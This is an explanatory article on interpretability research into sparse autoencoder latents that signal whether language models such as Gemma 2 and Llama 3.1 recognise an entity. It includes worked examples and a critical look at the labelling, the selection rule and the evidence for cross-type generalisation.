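# Sparse autoencoder latents that mark entities as known or unknown in language models

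## What is a sparse autoencoder latent, and where does a model represent an entity?

Language models such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama answer many questions about people, films and places correctly. They answer others with fluent but made-up claims, called hallucinations, and sometimes they decline to answer. Part of the difference between these cases is already present inside the network once it has processed the name in the question, before it starts to answer.

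In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give two prompts for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model: "When was the player LeBron James born?" and "When was the player Wilson Brown born?" LeBron James is a famous basketball player, while Wilson Brown does not exist. The activation of one *latent* rises above zero at the first name, and that of a different latent does so at the second. Latents are entries in a dictionary of directions that an auxiliary network, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), learned from Gemma's internal vectors. Interpreting their activations requires knowing what those vectors are and at which point in a sentence to read them.

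### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the sprinter Pietro Mennea, whose name becomes the four tokens Piet, ro, Men and nea. The model turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (26 in Gemma 2 2B and 32 in Llama 3.1 8B).

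Each layer works in two steps. Its attention sublayer moves information between tokens, and its MLP sublayer, a small feed-forward network, then processes each token by itself. Neither step overwrites the vector. Both add to it, so that for any one token

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where x(ℓ) is the token's vector after layer ℓ, and a(ℓ) and m(ℓ) are the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It does no computing of its own. It is the channel through which layers communicate, and whatever an early layer writes there stays until a later layer cancels it. A researcher who wants to know what the model has worked out about a token by the ninth layer can therefore read a single vector.

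Attention in these models runs only backwards: a token can draw on the tokens before it and never on those after it.

### Why researchers read the last token of a name

That restriction largely determines where to look for the model's representation of an entity. At "Wilson", the model has not yet processed "Brown", and many Wilsons are famous. Only the last token of the name, the *entity-final token*, can attend to all the name's other tokens.

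Geva and colleagues tested what information accumulates at the entity-final token in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. They used about 1,200 prompts for each model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and included only prompts that the model completed correctly. They took the vector at that token in a middle or upper layer and ranked the vocabulary by applying the model's own output step, which normally converts the top layer's vector into a prediction of the next token. This translation into vocabulary is approximate, and least reliable in early layers. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, the top-ranked tokens included Marvel, Ultron, Avenger and Stark. At its highest, the share of the 50 top-ranked tokens that also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject was close to half, much larger than at other positions in the prompt. Setting the MLP outputs at the entity-final token to zero for ten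 consecutive early layers reduced this share by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. Early MLPs therefore add most of this information.

The model predicts the next word at the end of the prompt, so the attributes still have to move there from the name. When Geva and colleagues blocked the prompt's last token from attending to the name across a window of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer dropped by up to 60%. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention sublayer wrote to the last position a vector whose top-ranked token was the model's eventual answer. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, later identified individual attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention sublayer) that attend mostly to the name and extract its attributes, including some irrelevant to the question.

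In an earlier experiment, described in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) also found that the last token of the subject was important. They corrupted the input to GPT-2 XL, restored internal states one at a time, and measured how much of the original prediction came back. Restoring states at that token had a strong effect as early as layer 15 of 48, and the MLPs there contributed about four times as much as attention. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022) studied GPT-J and also found a strong effect of attention at that token in the very first layers. They think this attention combines the fragments of the name into one name.

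Later studies found similar results in models newer than GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-J (2021). Ferrando and colleagues found a similar circuit in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, in which early heads merge the name into its last token and later heads carry attributes to the end of the prompt. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) locates the same two sites in every language model it tests. *Relation Before Entity* (2026) reports that information about the entity is available at the entity's own token from the earliest layers, but begins to control the output later than the relation (such as "was born in") does, by 31 to 44% of the network's depth.

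The entity-final vector holds a great deal about most names but loses part of some. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) reports regenerating whole names from that vector alone, without surrounding context, about 65% of the time, compared with 9% for random three-token strings. The loss probably matters less for a latent that only distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones than for a study of how models spell.

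### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector

No single entry of a residual-stream vector has a clear meaning. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: the model represents many more concepts than the vector has entries, each concept corresponds to a direction, and the vector at any token is roughly the sum of the few directions that apply there. An SAE tries to undo the sum. It has an encoder and a decoder:

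a(x) = JumpReLU(x·W_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = a₁(x)·d₁ + a₂(x)·d₂ + … + b_dec

The encoder computes one weighted sum of the vector's entries for each latent. JumpReLU then compares that number with a threshold, which training sets separately for each latent. A number above the threshold passes unchanged and anything below it becomes zero. What comes out is the latent's activation, aⱼ(x). The decoder multiplies each activation by that latent's fixed direction, dⱼ, and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximation of the original vector. Training minimises

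‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second adds a penalty of λ for each nonzero latent, which makes the autoencoder sparse. The formula has no term for players, names or knowledge, and training uses no labels.

As a toy example, suppose the residual stream has two entries and the dictionary has three latents. Each latent has a threshold of 1, no bias terms, and encoder weights equal to its direction.

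| Latent | Direction | First token, x = (3, 2): weighted sum → activation | Second token, x = (3, 0.5): weighted sum → activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 → 2 | 0.5 → 0 |
| C | (−0.6, −0.8) | −3.4 → 0 | −2.2 → 0 |
| Decoder's sum | | (3, 2) | (3, 0) |

For the first token, the decoder recovers the vector exactly, as 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0, 1). For the second, it misses by 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. With λ at 0.3 and one active latent, the total loss is 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55. Making B active too would remove the error but raise the sparsity penalty to 0.6, so on this token training favours a threshold that keeps B inactive.

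B's *activation* is 2 at the first token and 0 at the second, while its *direction* is (0, 1) at both. The claim that a latent fires on invented names is about its activation, and the claim that pushing the model along a latent makes it refuse is about its direction, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other. In *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), the encoder weights start training as a copy of the directions but can drift away from them afterwards. A latent can therefore detect a property well even if its direction has little effect on later layers. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction between an encoder view and a decoder view of a latent.

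### Other ways to find a direction, and ways to test one

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that a researcher fits with labels. Given vectors x from names in two labelled groups, the fitting procedure looks for weights w and a constant b that make w·x + b positive for one group and negative for the other. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, trained probes to tell which entity a mention refers to, using the mention's last token. Across five models, among them Llama 3 8B, the probes did best about a fifth of the way up the network. A *difference-of-means direction* is simpler than a probe. It is the average vector of one group minus the average vector of the other.

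Both methods require the researcher to choose a concept in advance, whereas an SAE supplies a list of candidates. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that this is the SAE's real advantage, since simple baselines have outperformed SAEs in large evaluations where the concept was specified beforehand.

Studies often score a detector by its *AUROC*, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. If a latent has activations of 5, 4 and 1 on three known names and 2 and 0 on two unknown ones, it ranks the known name higher in five of the six pairs, so its AUROC is 0.83. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. Ferrando and colleagues report 0.73 for a latent that separates a chat model's right answers from its wrong ones.

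An AUROC describes a correlation. To find out whether a direction has effects, researchers intervene. *Steering* adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

x → x + αd

This is the same operation as turning up the latent's activation by α in the decoder's sum. Adding 4 times B's direction to (3, 0.5) gives (3, 4.5). *Ablation* takes something away. One version subtracts the vector's component along d, which turns (3, 2) into (3, 0) if d is B's direction. Ferrando and colleagues make the removal permanent by editing every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that no layer can write along d. Geva and colleagues set whole sublayers to zero, which is a much less selective ablation.

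### Base models, chat models and the public SAE suites

Pretraining a model to predict text produces a *base model*. Further training to follow instructions turns it into a *chat model*, which usually has "IT" or "Instruct" in its name. Declining to answer for lack of information is mostly a chat-model behavior, and developers deliberately trained the chat versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to do it. Most public SAEs, however, are trained on base models.

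Ferrando and colleagues relied mainly on two such collections. Gemma Scope covers every layer of the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents. The main release has more than 400 SAEs, and the whole project used over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3, which is why most researchers use existing SAEs instead of training their own. Its only SAEs for chat models are for Gemma 2 9B IT at layers 9, 20 and 31, so the 2B chat model has none.

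Llama Scope consists of 256 SAEs for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, each with 8 or 32 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. He et al. trained them with Top-K, which keeps only the K largest activations at each token, so a latent can be set to zero just because others are stronger. After training, they replaced Top-K with a fixed threshold, as in JumpReLU, so that each latent activates independently of the others.

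Both collections now have successors, and chat models have better coverage. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) covers all layers of Gemma 3 at five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Every SAE for a base model has a counterpart for the chat model, which the team made by training the base SAE further on real user prompts and the chat model's own replies. The team had by then made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, according to its post *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 much like the first Gemma Scope covered Gemma 2, with all of its SAEs trained on base models except those for Qwen3.5-27B.

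*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) fills part of that gap with SAEs for the instruction-tuned Qwen3 models, though these SAEs were trained on web pages, not conversations. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes SAEs with 131,072 latents for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the chat version of the Llama model that Ferrando and colleagues studied. These SAEs were trained on about one third chat and two thirds pretraining text.

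## How were the known-entity and unknown-entity latents found?

Gemma Scope provides thousands of unlabeled latents for each of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B. To find the ones that respond to whether the model recognizes a name, a researcher needs a group of names the model knows, a group it doesn't know, and a way to compare how each latent behaves on the two. Ferrando and colleagues formed the groups by testing the model itself.

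### Sorting entities by the model's own answers

The data came from Wikidata, a public, structured database of facts. It covered four types of entity and included some of the facts Wikidata lists about each entity.

| Type | Number of entities | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
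| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, publication year, genre |

That makes 34,734 entities. Since a base model only continues text, Ferrando and colleagues wrote sentences that stop just before an attribute, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and had the base versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B complete them.

In this prompt, the film comes before the attribute. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector at "Men" is the same whether the attribute that follows is the director or the running time. Anything a latent detects there is therefore about the film, not the attribute. Another prompt, "The place of birth of the player Michael Jordan is", has the opposite order, so the vector at "Jordan" can also contain information about the attribute.

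To mark the answers, they used fuzzy string matching, which scores how similar two strings are, so that a small difference in spelling does not make an answer wrong. They then applied a simple rule:

- An entity is *known* if the model gets at least two of its attributes right.
- An entity is *unknown* if the model gets all of them wrong.
- They discard the rest, which means every entity with exactly one right answer.

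These labels describe a model's performance rather than an entity's fame, so the same player can be known for the 9B model and unknown for the 2B model. The entities come from Wikidata, so the unknown ones are real but mostly obscure. The player Leo Barnhorst, for example, is unknown for Gemma 2 2B. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), which examines a family of Polish models, instead groups athletes, cities, writers and musicians by how well known they are.

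Ferrando and colleagues split the entities into a training set (50%), a validation set (10%) and a test set (40%). They used the training set to search for latents, the validation set to choose how strongly to steer in later experiments, and the test set for the questions in those experiments.

### Measuring how well a latent separates the two groups

For every prompt, they took the residual-stream vector at the entity-final token in each layer, ran it through that layer's SAE and recorded which latents were active. The firing frequency of latent j in layer ℓ is the share of prompts on which its activation is above zero:

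f_known(ℓ, j) = (known-entity prompts with a(ℓ, j) > 0) / (all known-entity prompts)

f_unknown(ℓ, j) = (unknown-entity prompts with a(ℓ, j) > 0) / (all unknown-entity prompts)

The separation scores are the differences between the two:

s_known(ℓ, j) = f_known(ℓ, j) − f_unknown(ℓ, j)

s_unknown(ℓ, j) = f_unknown(ℓ, j) − f_known(ℓ, j)

A latent that fires on 80% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones has a known score of 0.7 and an unknown score of −0.7. Since each score is the negative of the other, ranking latents by either score for a single type of entity puts the best known-entity latents at one end and the best unknown-entity latents at the other.

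The score has a direct relation to AUROC. Suppose the only information is whether the latent fires. It ranks a known entity above an unknown one when it fires on the known entity alone, and a tie counts as half. Adding up the cases gives

AUROC = (1 + s_known) / 2

so a separation score of 0.7 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.85. Like AUROC, the score does not depend on how many known and unknown entities there are.

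The score ignores how strongly a latent fires, so an activation of 0.1 counts as much as an activation of 50. (When Ferrando and colleagues later looked for latents that separate a chat model's right answers from its wrong ones, they compared activation levels instead.) The score also treats different kinds of error as equal. A latent that fires on 70% of known entities and no unknown ones scores 0.7, as does one that fires on every known entity and 30% of unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues report that the high-scoring latents fire almost exclusively on one group, which is closer to the first case.

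Some latents will separate any two groups slightly by chance, because even the smallest Gemma Scope dictionaries provide more than 400,000 candidates across the 26 layers. A rough calculation suggests that this is a minor problem. If each group had 1,000 entities, the score of a latent equally likely to fire on either group would vary around zero with a standard deviation of at most 0.022, and the highest score among 400,000 such latents would be only about 0.1. A latent that fires almost exclusively on one group must therefore respond to a real difference between the groups, although the score alone doesn't show what that difference is.

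### Choosing one latent for all four types

A latent for famous basketball players would have an excellent score on players and be useless for films. To find latents that work for every type, Ferrando and colleagues computed the separation score for each type t separately and kept the lowest of the four:

minimum score(ℓ, j) = min over t of s_known(ℓ, j, t)

Of all the latents in all the layers, the *known-entity latent* has the highest minimum s_known, and the *unknown-entity latent* has the highest minimum s_unknown.

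The following figures are invented. They show how this rule can reject the latent with the better average.

| | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent P fires on known / unknown | 95% / 5% | 90% / 5% | 30% / 20% | 80% / 5% | | |
| Latent P, separation score | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 | **0.65** | 0.10 |
| Latent Q fires on known / unknown | 65% / 10% | 70% / 10% | 60% / 10% | 65% / 10% | | |
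| Latent Q, separation score | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | **0.50** |

P scores higher than Q on three of the four entity types and has the higher average. But it hardly distinguishes known cities from unknown ones, so its minimum is 0.10, and Q ranks higher with a minimum of 0.50. P might be a latent for celebrities and their works. Q's behavior is much harder to explain by one type of entity, which is the property Ferrando and colleagues were looking for.

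The selected latent may not be the best one for films or for players, so its accuracy on a single type may understate how well the model's activations separate known from unknown entities of that type. Using the minimum also gives the hardest type a lot of influence over the selection, even if that type is hard only because its labels are poor.

Before making the final choice, Ferrando and colleagues also excluded every latent that fires on more than 2% of random tokens from the Pile, a large collection of varied text. They did this to keep latents that are specific to entities. A latent for common phrases, for instance, might fire at the end of famous titles but not obscure ones, which would give it a good separation score, but it would also fire throughout ordinary prose. In the invented example, if Q fired on 3% of Pile tokens, the filter would remove it and P would be chosen despite its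 weakness on cities.

The latents selected in Gemma 2 2B fire much less often than this limit allows. On FineWeb, a corpus of web text, the known-entity latent fires on about 0.6% of tokens and the unknown-entity latent on about 0.5%.

This procedure uses the labels only to choose among existing directions, so they have a much smaller role than in a linear probe, where they determine the direction.

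### Where in the network the latents are

Ferrando and colleagues plotted the scores of the five best latents in every layer for each type of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, the scores for all four types rise through the early layers, peak around layer 9 of 26 and then level off.

They also plotted the highest minimum score in each layer, which they call MaxMin:

MaxMin(ℓ) = max over j of [min over t of s_known(ℓ, j, t)]

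A layer has a low MaxMin if no single latent works for all four entity types, even if it has an excellent latent for players and another for songs. MaxMin also rises towards the middle layers. Early layers have more specialised latents that separate known from unknown entities less well, while the middle layers have latents that work across all four types. The trend is similar in Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers, and in a replication on Llama 3.1 8B.

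Ferrando and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy, in which general features develop out of specialised ones. The rise fits Geva and colleagues' finding that early MLPs add most of the information about an entity. The plateau also makes sense, because that information normally stays in the residual stream, where later SAEs can pick it up.

The evidence for a hierarchy is less direct, however. Each layer has its own SAE, so a latent in layer 9 and a latent in layer 15 are separate even if they respond to the same thing. One layer's SAE might represent a general property with a single latent, while another's might use several specialised latents. A low MaxMin in an early layer could therefore mean that the model has no general signal there yet, or that it has one and the SAE has split it across several latents.

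In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent with the highest minimum score is in layer 13, and the top unknown-entity latent is in layer 15. In Gemma 2 9B, they are in layers 22 and 21. All four are near the halfway point of their network, later than the peak in layer 9. The exact layers probably mean little, because scores on a plateau are close together and small differences decide which latent ranks first. The second and third unknown-entity latents in Gemma 2 2B, for example, are in layers 9 and 10.

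### What the selected latents fire on

The paper illustrates the selected pair in Gemma 2 2B with short phrases that mostly differ by a name, a word or a letter:

| The known-entity latent fires on | The unknown-entity latent fires on |
|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan |
| the player LeBron James | the player Wilson Brown |
| the city of San Francisco | the city of Anthon |
| the movie 12 Angry Men | the movie 20 Angry Men |
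| the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine" | the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine" |

The "Jordan" and "Joordan" pair is less informative than some of the others. "Joordan" is a misspelling, and the tokenizer probably splits it into different pieces from "Jordan", so a latent that responds only to unusual fragments could separate the two names without encoding anything about basketball.

"20 Angry Men" is harder to explain in this way. It differs from the real title only in the number, and both "20" and "Men" are common, so the latent must depend on the combination. Attention must therefore have carried information about the number forward to the end of the title. The same applies to "Turquoise Submarine", which ends with the same word as the real song title. That phrase also mentions the Beatles, so a famous name nearby is not enough to prevent the unknown-entity latent from firing.

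The search used real entities whose attributes the model got wrong, but the latent it selected also responds to invented names such as Wilson Brown and "20 Angry Men". This would be expected if obscure real names and invented names are equally unfamiliar to the model. Ferrando and colleagues show similar behavior for companies, landmarks and made-up places. These few chosen phrases only illustrate the pattern, while the separation scores measure how often it holds.

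### Can the labels support the search?

Everything above depends on sorting entities by a short quiz, and a short quiz makes mistakes in both directions.

Lucky guesses can make an unknown entity look known. A model with no information about a film can still correctly guess that it is a drama, and it can often infer a city's country from the spelling of the city's name. Fuzzy matching may also count some wrong answers as correct. "1963" and "1968" share three of their four characters, so a lenient threshold would accept one for the other.

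The rule is also easier to satisfy for types with more attributes, because the model has more chances to guess two answers correctly. Suppose that every blind guess has a 20% chance of being right and that the model gets one prompt for each attribute in the table. The chance of two or more lucky answers is then about 10% for a player, with three attributes, and about 34% for a film, with six. The 20% figure is only illustrative, since the real chances vary a lot between attributes and would be lower for a film's screenwriter.

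*Knowledge that the quiz misses* has the opposite effect. A model could have plenty of information about a player's style, awards and injuries and still get the birthplace, birth date and teams wrong. Cities are the clearest case, because country is their only attribute that is not a number. If the model gets the country right but the population, elevation and coordinates wrong, the city has one right answer and is left out of both groups. A city counts as known only if the model gets at least one figure right, and as unknown only if the city is so obscure, or its name so misleading, that the model gets even the country wrong.

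Shared names cause a further problem, since many songs have the same title. If the Wikidata entry is a little-known song called "Hello", the model may answer with facts about Adele's hit and get everything wrong, so the entry gets an unknown label. But the title is very familiar, and the vector at its last token may well reflect that.

Ferrando and colleagues accept that such errors occur, writing that the model could guess attributes of an entity it does not know, or fail to recall the chosen attributes of one it does. They say they wanted a "reasonable differentiation" between entities, not a perfect classification. Their first version, from November 2024, does not include this passage, which they added to the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

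As a defence of the search, the reply is a good one. Suppose a share e₁ of the entities with a known label are really unknown, a share e₂ of those with an unknown label are really known, and latents respond to these entities just as they do to others of their true group. Then

measured score = (1 − e₁ − e₂) × true score

If e₁ is 10% and e₂ is 20%, even a perfect latent scores only 0.7. These errors make latents look worse than they are, but they shrink every latent's score on a given type by the same factor, so the latents' ranking on that type stays the same.

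The order of the minimum scores can change, though, if some types have worse labels than others. For example, one invented latent might have a true score of 0.6 on cities and 0.8 on every other type, so its true minimum is 0.6. Another might have 0.7 on cities and 0.5 on the rest, so its true minimum is 0.5. If poor labels halve all the scores on cities, the measured minimums become 0.30 and 0.35. The second latent would then be chosen, and it would be a reasonable detector but not the best one available.

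Errors that follow a pattern are more serious. If the model tends to guess right about cities with revealing names, such names will be more common in the known group, and a latent that responds to the form of a name will appear to detect knowledge. More data would not fix this, because the bias is in the labels. Anything else that correlates with right answers, such as how often a name appears in text, can cause the same problem.

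The reply does not address the effect of discarding the middle. In itself the decision is sensible. An entity with one right answer could be a lucky guess or a case of partial knowledge, and leaving it out makes both groups cleaner. But it also makes the split between them look sharper than it may be. Here is a last set of invented figures, for players with three attributes each:

| Right answers | Latent fires on | Label |
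|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | unknown |
| 1 | 40% | discarded |
| 2 | 70% | known |
| 3 | 100% | known |

Each additional right answer raises this latent's firing rate by the same amount, so there is no threshold between known and unknown. If each row has the same number of players, the latent fires on 85% of the known group and 10% of the unknown group, for a separation score of 0.75. If the players with one right answer were included in either group, the score would be 0.60.

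So a high separation score is compatible with either a gradual signal or a switch. The score measures performance only on the clearer cases, not on the middle group of entities about which the model has a little information. A name that someone types into a chatbot may easily belong to that group.

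## Do the same latents work for players, films, cities, songs and other entities?

Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the directions they found generalise across "players, films, songs, cities, and more". That conclusion combines three claims that need different evidence:

- One latent separates known from unknown entities in all four types used in the search.
- The same latent works for types that played no part in the search, such as companies.
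- A detector fitted on one type, such as athletes, works on another, such as cities.

A latent could do well on the four entity types used to find it but fail on companies. A model could also have a general signal that a detector trained only on cities misses.

### The four types used in the search

The latents' success on these four types is partly a result of how they were selected. The selection rule ranks each latent by its worst score across the types, so a latent that failed on cities could not come first unless every other latent also failed on at least one type. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) later tested whether the chat version of Gemma 2 2B relies on these latents. It inherits the same selection because it uses the same pair (latent 7957 in layer 13 and latent 11898 in layer 15), along with the same entities and labels.

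But the selected latent's worst score can still be low, even if it is the highest worst score of any latent. If Gemma had one signal for famous players and an unrelated one for famous films, the highest worst score could be close to zero. Chance would not raise it much. By the same rough calculation as before, the best score expected from chance falls from about 0.1 for a single type to about 0.04 for the worst of four, if chance differences in the four types are independent. A latent that fires almost exclusively on one group in every type is therefore a real discovery about Gemma, even though the search was designed to find such a latent.

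Ferrando and colleagues report separation scores for the training half of their data. The top latent in a search usually ranks first partly by chance, so its score on new entities should be lower, though probably only slightly, given the thousands of entities per type. Scores on held-out players would show whether a latent fits only the players in the training half, but not whether it works for a type that was missing from the search.

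A harder test would leave one entity type out of the search and then test the chosen latent on it. In the earlier invented example, a search without cities would pick latent P over the all-round latent Q, and P would then fail on cities. Including cities in the search avoids this mistake, but the chosen latent could still fail on companies or books. Ferrando and colleagues searched all four types together, so their scores don't show how well a latent chosen on three types would work on the fourth.

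### Songs released after the models' training data

The best numbers for entities outside the search come from 283 song titles. Ferrando and colleagues chose songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff (the end of their training data), which the paper gives as August 2024. Songs are one of the four entity types used in the search, so this tests the latents on new entities but not on a new type.

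Songs that did not exist when a model's training data ended can be labeled unknown without quizzing the model, because it cannot have learned facts about them. Lucky guesses and badly chosen questions therefore don't affect the labels. The unknown-entity latent should fire on these titles, and the known-entity latent should not.

| Model | Known-entity latent fires | Unknown-entity latent fires | Neither fires (at least) |
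|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 6% | 53% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 55% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.4% | 76% | 11% |

The last column gives the share of titles on which neither latent fires, assuming the two never fire on the same title. For Gemma 2 2B, this is 100 − 6 − 53 = 41%. Any overlap would make the share larger.

In all three models, the unknown-entity latent fires more often than the known-entity latent, but it fails to fire on 47% of the songs in Gemma 2 2B (about 133 titles), 45% in Gemma 2 9B (about 127) and 24% in Llama 3.1 8B (about 68). A safeguard triggered only by this latent would miss almost half of the songs in either Gemma model. The latent's failure to fire is therefore weak evidence that the model knows a song.

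The opposite rule, treating every song as unknown unless the known-entity latent fires, would flag 94%, 78% and 87% of the unfamiliar songs. These figures mean little without a group of familiar songs for comparison. If the latent never fired, the rule would flag every unfamiliar song, but it would also flag every familiar one. Without familiar songs, the test also cannot give a separation score.

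Llama's unknown-entity latent may fire on more new songs partly because it fires more readily in general. It fires on 2.6% of tokens in ordinary web text, compared with 0.5% for the one in Gemma 2 2B and 0.9% for the one in Gemma 2 9B.

Some of the apparent errors may be reasonable given the titles. As with the little-known "Hello", a new song may share its title with an old hit, and Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that titles may overlap with the pretraining data. This could explain some of the known-entity latent's activations and some of the unknown-entity latent's misses. A title made of everyday words may also look like an ordinary phrase, so there would be little reason to expect either latent to fire. Without a breakdown by title, we can't tell how many of the misses have these causes.

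### Companies, landmarks and invented places

Ferrando and colleagues give examples for entity types they did not use in their search for the latents. They had a language model write two sets of about twenty sentences and marked where each of the two latents fires in Gemma 2 2B.

One set mentions real things, most of them outside the four entity types used in the search, such as Walmart, FedEx, the Acropolis, the Sistine Chapel, the Galapagos Islands, Isaac Newton and the Mona Lisa. The other describes fantasy worlds, with inventions such as a sacred grove of Elthalas, a Quixium alloy and a Hivemind of Xarzith. Ferrando and colleagues take the activations as a sign that the latents are "highly general".

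The examples extend the range of the evidence, because a latent for sport and entertainment would have no obvious reason to fire on a delivery company. But individual examples can't show how often the latents correctly mark a company as known or unknown.

They are also easy cases, because all the real names are world-famous. The set contains no obscure companies or minor monuments, where a detector would be most useful. The sentences about real things read like an encyclopedia or an advertisement ("Many people use Dropbox for cloud storage"), while the others read like a fantasy novel, so the type of text could influence the latents along with the names.

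Even the fantasy sentences contain some familiar names. The Jabberwock and its vorpal blade come from a Lewis Carroll poem, and the philosopher's stone comes from alchemy. Among the invented names, "Xarzith" has the same weakness as "Joordan", while "Whispering Woods" and "Quantum Forge" are more useful because they are made of ordinary words.

The claim that the two latents already chosen work on other entity types is plausible but has not been measured. A proper test would be easy to design. One could ask Gemma about the founders and headquarters of several thousand companies, sort the companies by its answers, and calculate separation scores for those two latents.

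### Moving a probe from one type to another

The evidence that a detector fitted on one entity type works on another comes from linear probes, not SAE latents. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Grzegorz Brzezinka studied four instruction-tuned models from the Polish Bielik family, with 1.5, 4.5, 7 and 11 billion parameters.

He built a dataset with four domains: athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each domain has three groups of 42 entities:

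- **Famous:** for example the footballer Robert Lewandowski, the poet Adam Mickiewicz and the composer Fryderyk Chopin.
- **Obscure but real:** lower-league athletes, small villages, and minor authors and performers.
- **Fabricated:** invented names that sound properly Polish, in the style of "Roman Lewandowicz", with roughly the same length as the famous ones.

This makes 504 entities. Brzezinka measured separately, and only for athletes, whether the models answer correctly.

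Brzezinka put each name into a question in Polish, such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence". He then read the vector at the last token of the prompt, whereas Ferrando and colleagues read it at the last token of the name. He considers reading at the end of the prompt more cautious, because a rare string of letters can produce an unusual vector at the name itself, regardless of what the model knows about the entity.

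For each domain, he trained a probe at each layer to separate the 42 famous names from the 42 fabricated ones. On other names from the same domain, the best probes had AUROCs of 0.99 to 1.00. He then applied each probe to the other three domains without retraining it. This gave twelve pairs of training and test domains, six of which involve cities.

| Model | Mean AUROC, all 12 pairs | People to people | Pairs with cities |
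|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 1.5B | 0.987 | about 0.985 | about 0.990 |
| Bielik 4.5B | 0.959 | about 0.998 | about 0.920 |
| Bielik 7B | 0.919 | about 0.986 | about 0.853 |
| Bielik 11B | 0.931 | about 0.996 | about 0.867 |

Brzezinka reports the overall means and the gaps between the two kinds of pair, and the last two columns are calculated from these. A probe trained only on athletes works almost perfectly on writers and musicians at every model size. In one respect this is stronger evidence of generality than the scores of Ferrando and colleagues' latents, because the probe's training included no writers or musicians.

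The test is weaker in another respect, because AUROC measures only ranking. Suppose a probe gives positive scores to famous athletes and negative scores to fabricated ones. If it scores two famous cities at 9 and 8 and two fabricated cities at 4 and 3, its AUROC on cities is 1.0, but it would classify all four as famous because their scores are all positive. Anyone using the probe on cities would need some labeled cities to set a new threshold. An SAE latent has a fixed threshold, so its separation score measures whether that threshold works for each type.

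A probe can also distinguish obscure athletes from fabricated ones, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91, although the models should know almost nothing about either group. The activations therefore differ for invented names even when familiarity is similar, so part of what carries over from athletes to writers could be a signal for names that sound made up.

It is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Within the athletes, probes separate famous from obscure real names with an AUROC of at least 0.998, and neither group contains invented names. But the transfer figures only cover famous versus fabricated names, so they don't show how well a probe that separates famous from obscure athletes would work on writers.

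### Why the results for cities were worse

The lowest transfer scores are 0.637 from cities to athletes, in the 7B model, and 0.652 from cities to musicians, in the 11B model. (Brzezinka reports AUROC or one minus AUROC, whichever is larger, so scores this low could even come from a probe that ranks the names slightly backwards.)

Unlike the other domains, cities are places instead of people, and their question is worded differently. The Polish prompt begins "Kim jest" ("Who is") for a person and "Czym jest" ("What is") for a city. Brzezinka read the vector after the question, so it can contain information about the wording as well as the name.

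To separate the two explanations, he repeated the experiment for writers and cities with a question that suits both, "Co wiesz o …?" ("What do you know about …?"). With this wording, a probe trained on writers and tested on cities has an AUROC of at least 0.999 in all four models. The earlier drop from writers to cities was therefore due to the wording and not to a difference between people and places.

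The wording must have had a fairly specific effect. Suppose that asking "What is" added the same vector c to every city's representation. The probe's score would become

w·(x + c) + b = (w·x + b) + w·c

so every city's score would change by the same amount, w·c. The ranking would stay the same, and so would the AUROC. For the AUROC to fall, the change in wording must affect different cities by different amounts along the probe's direction.

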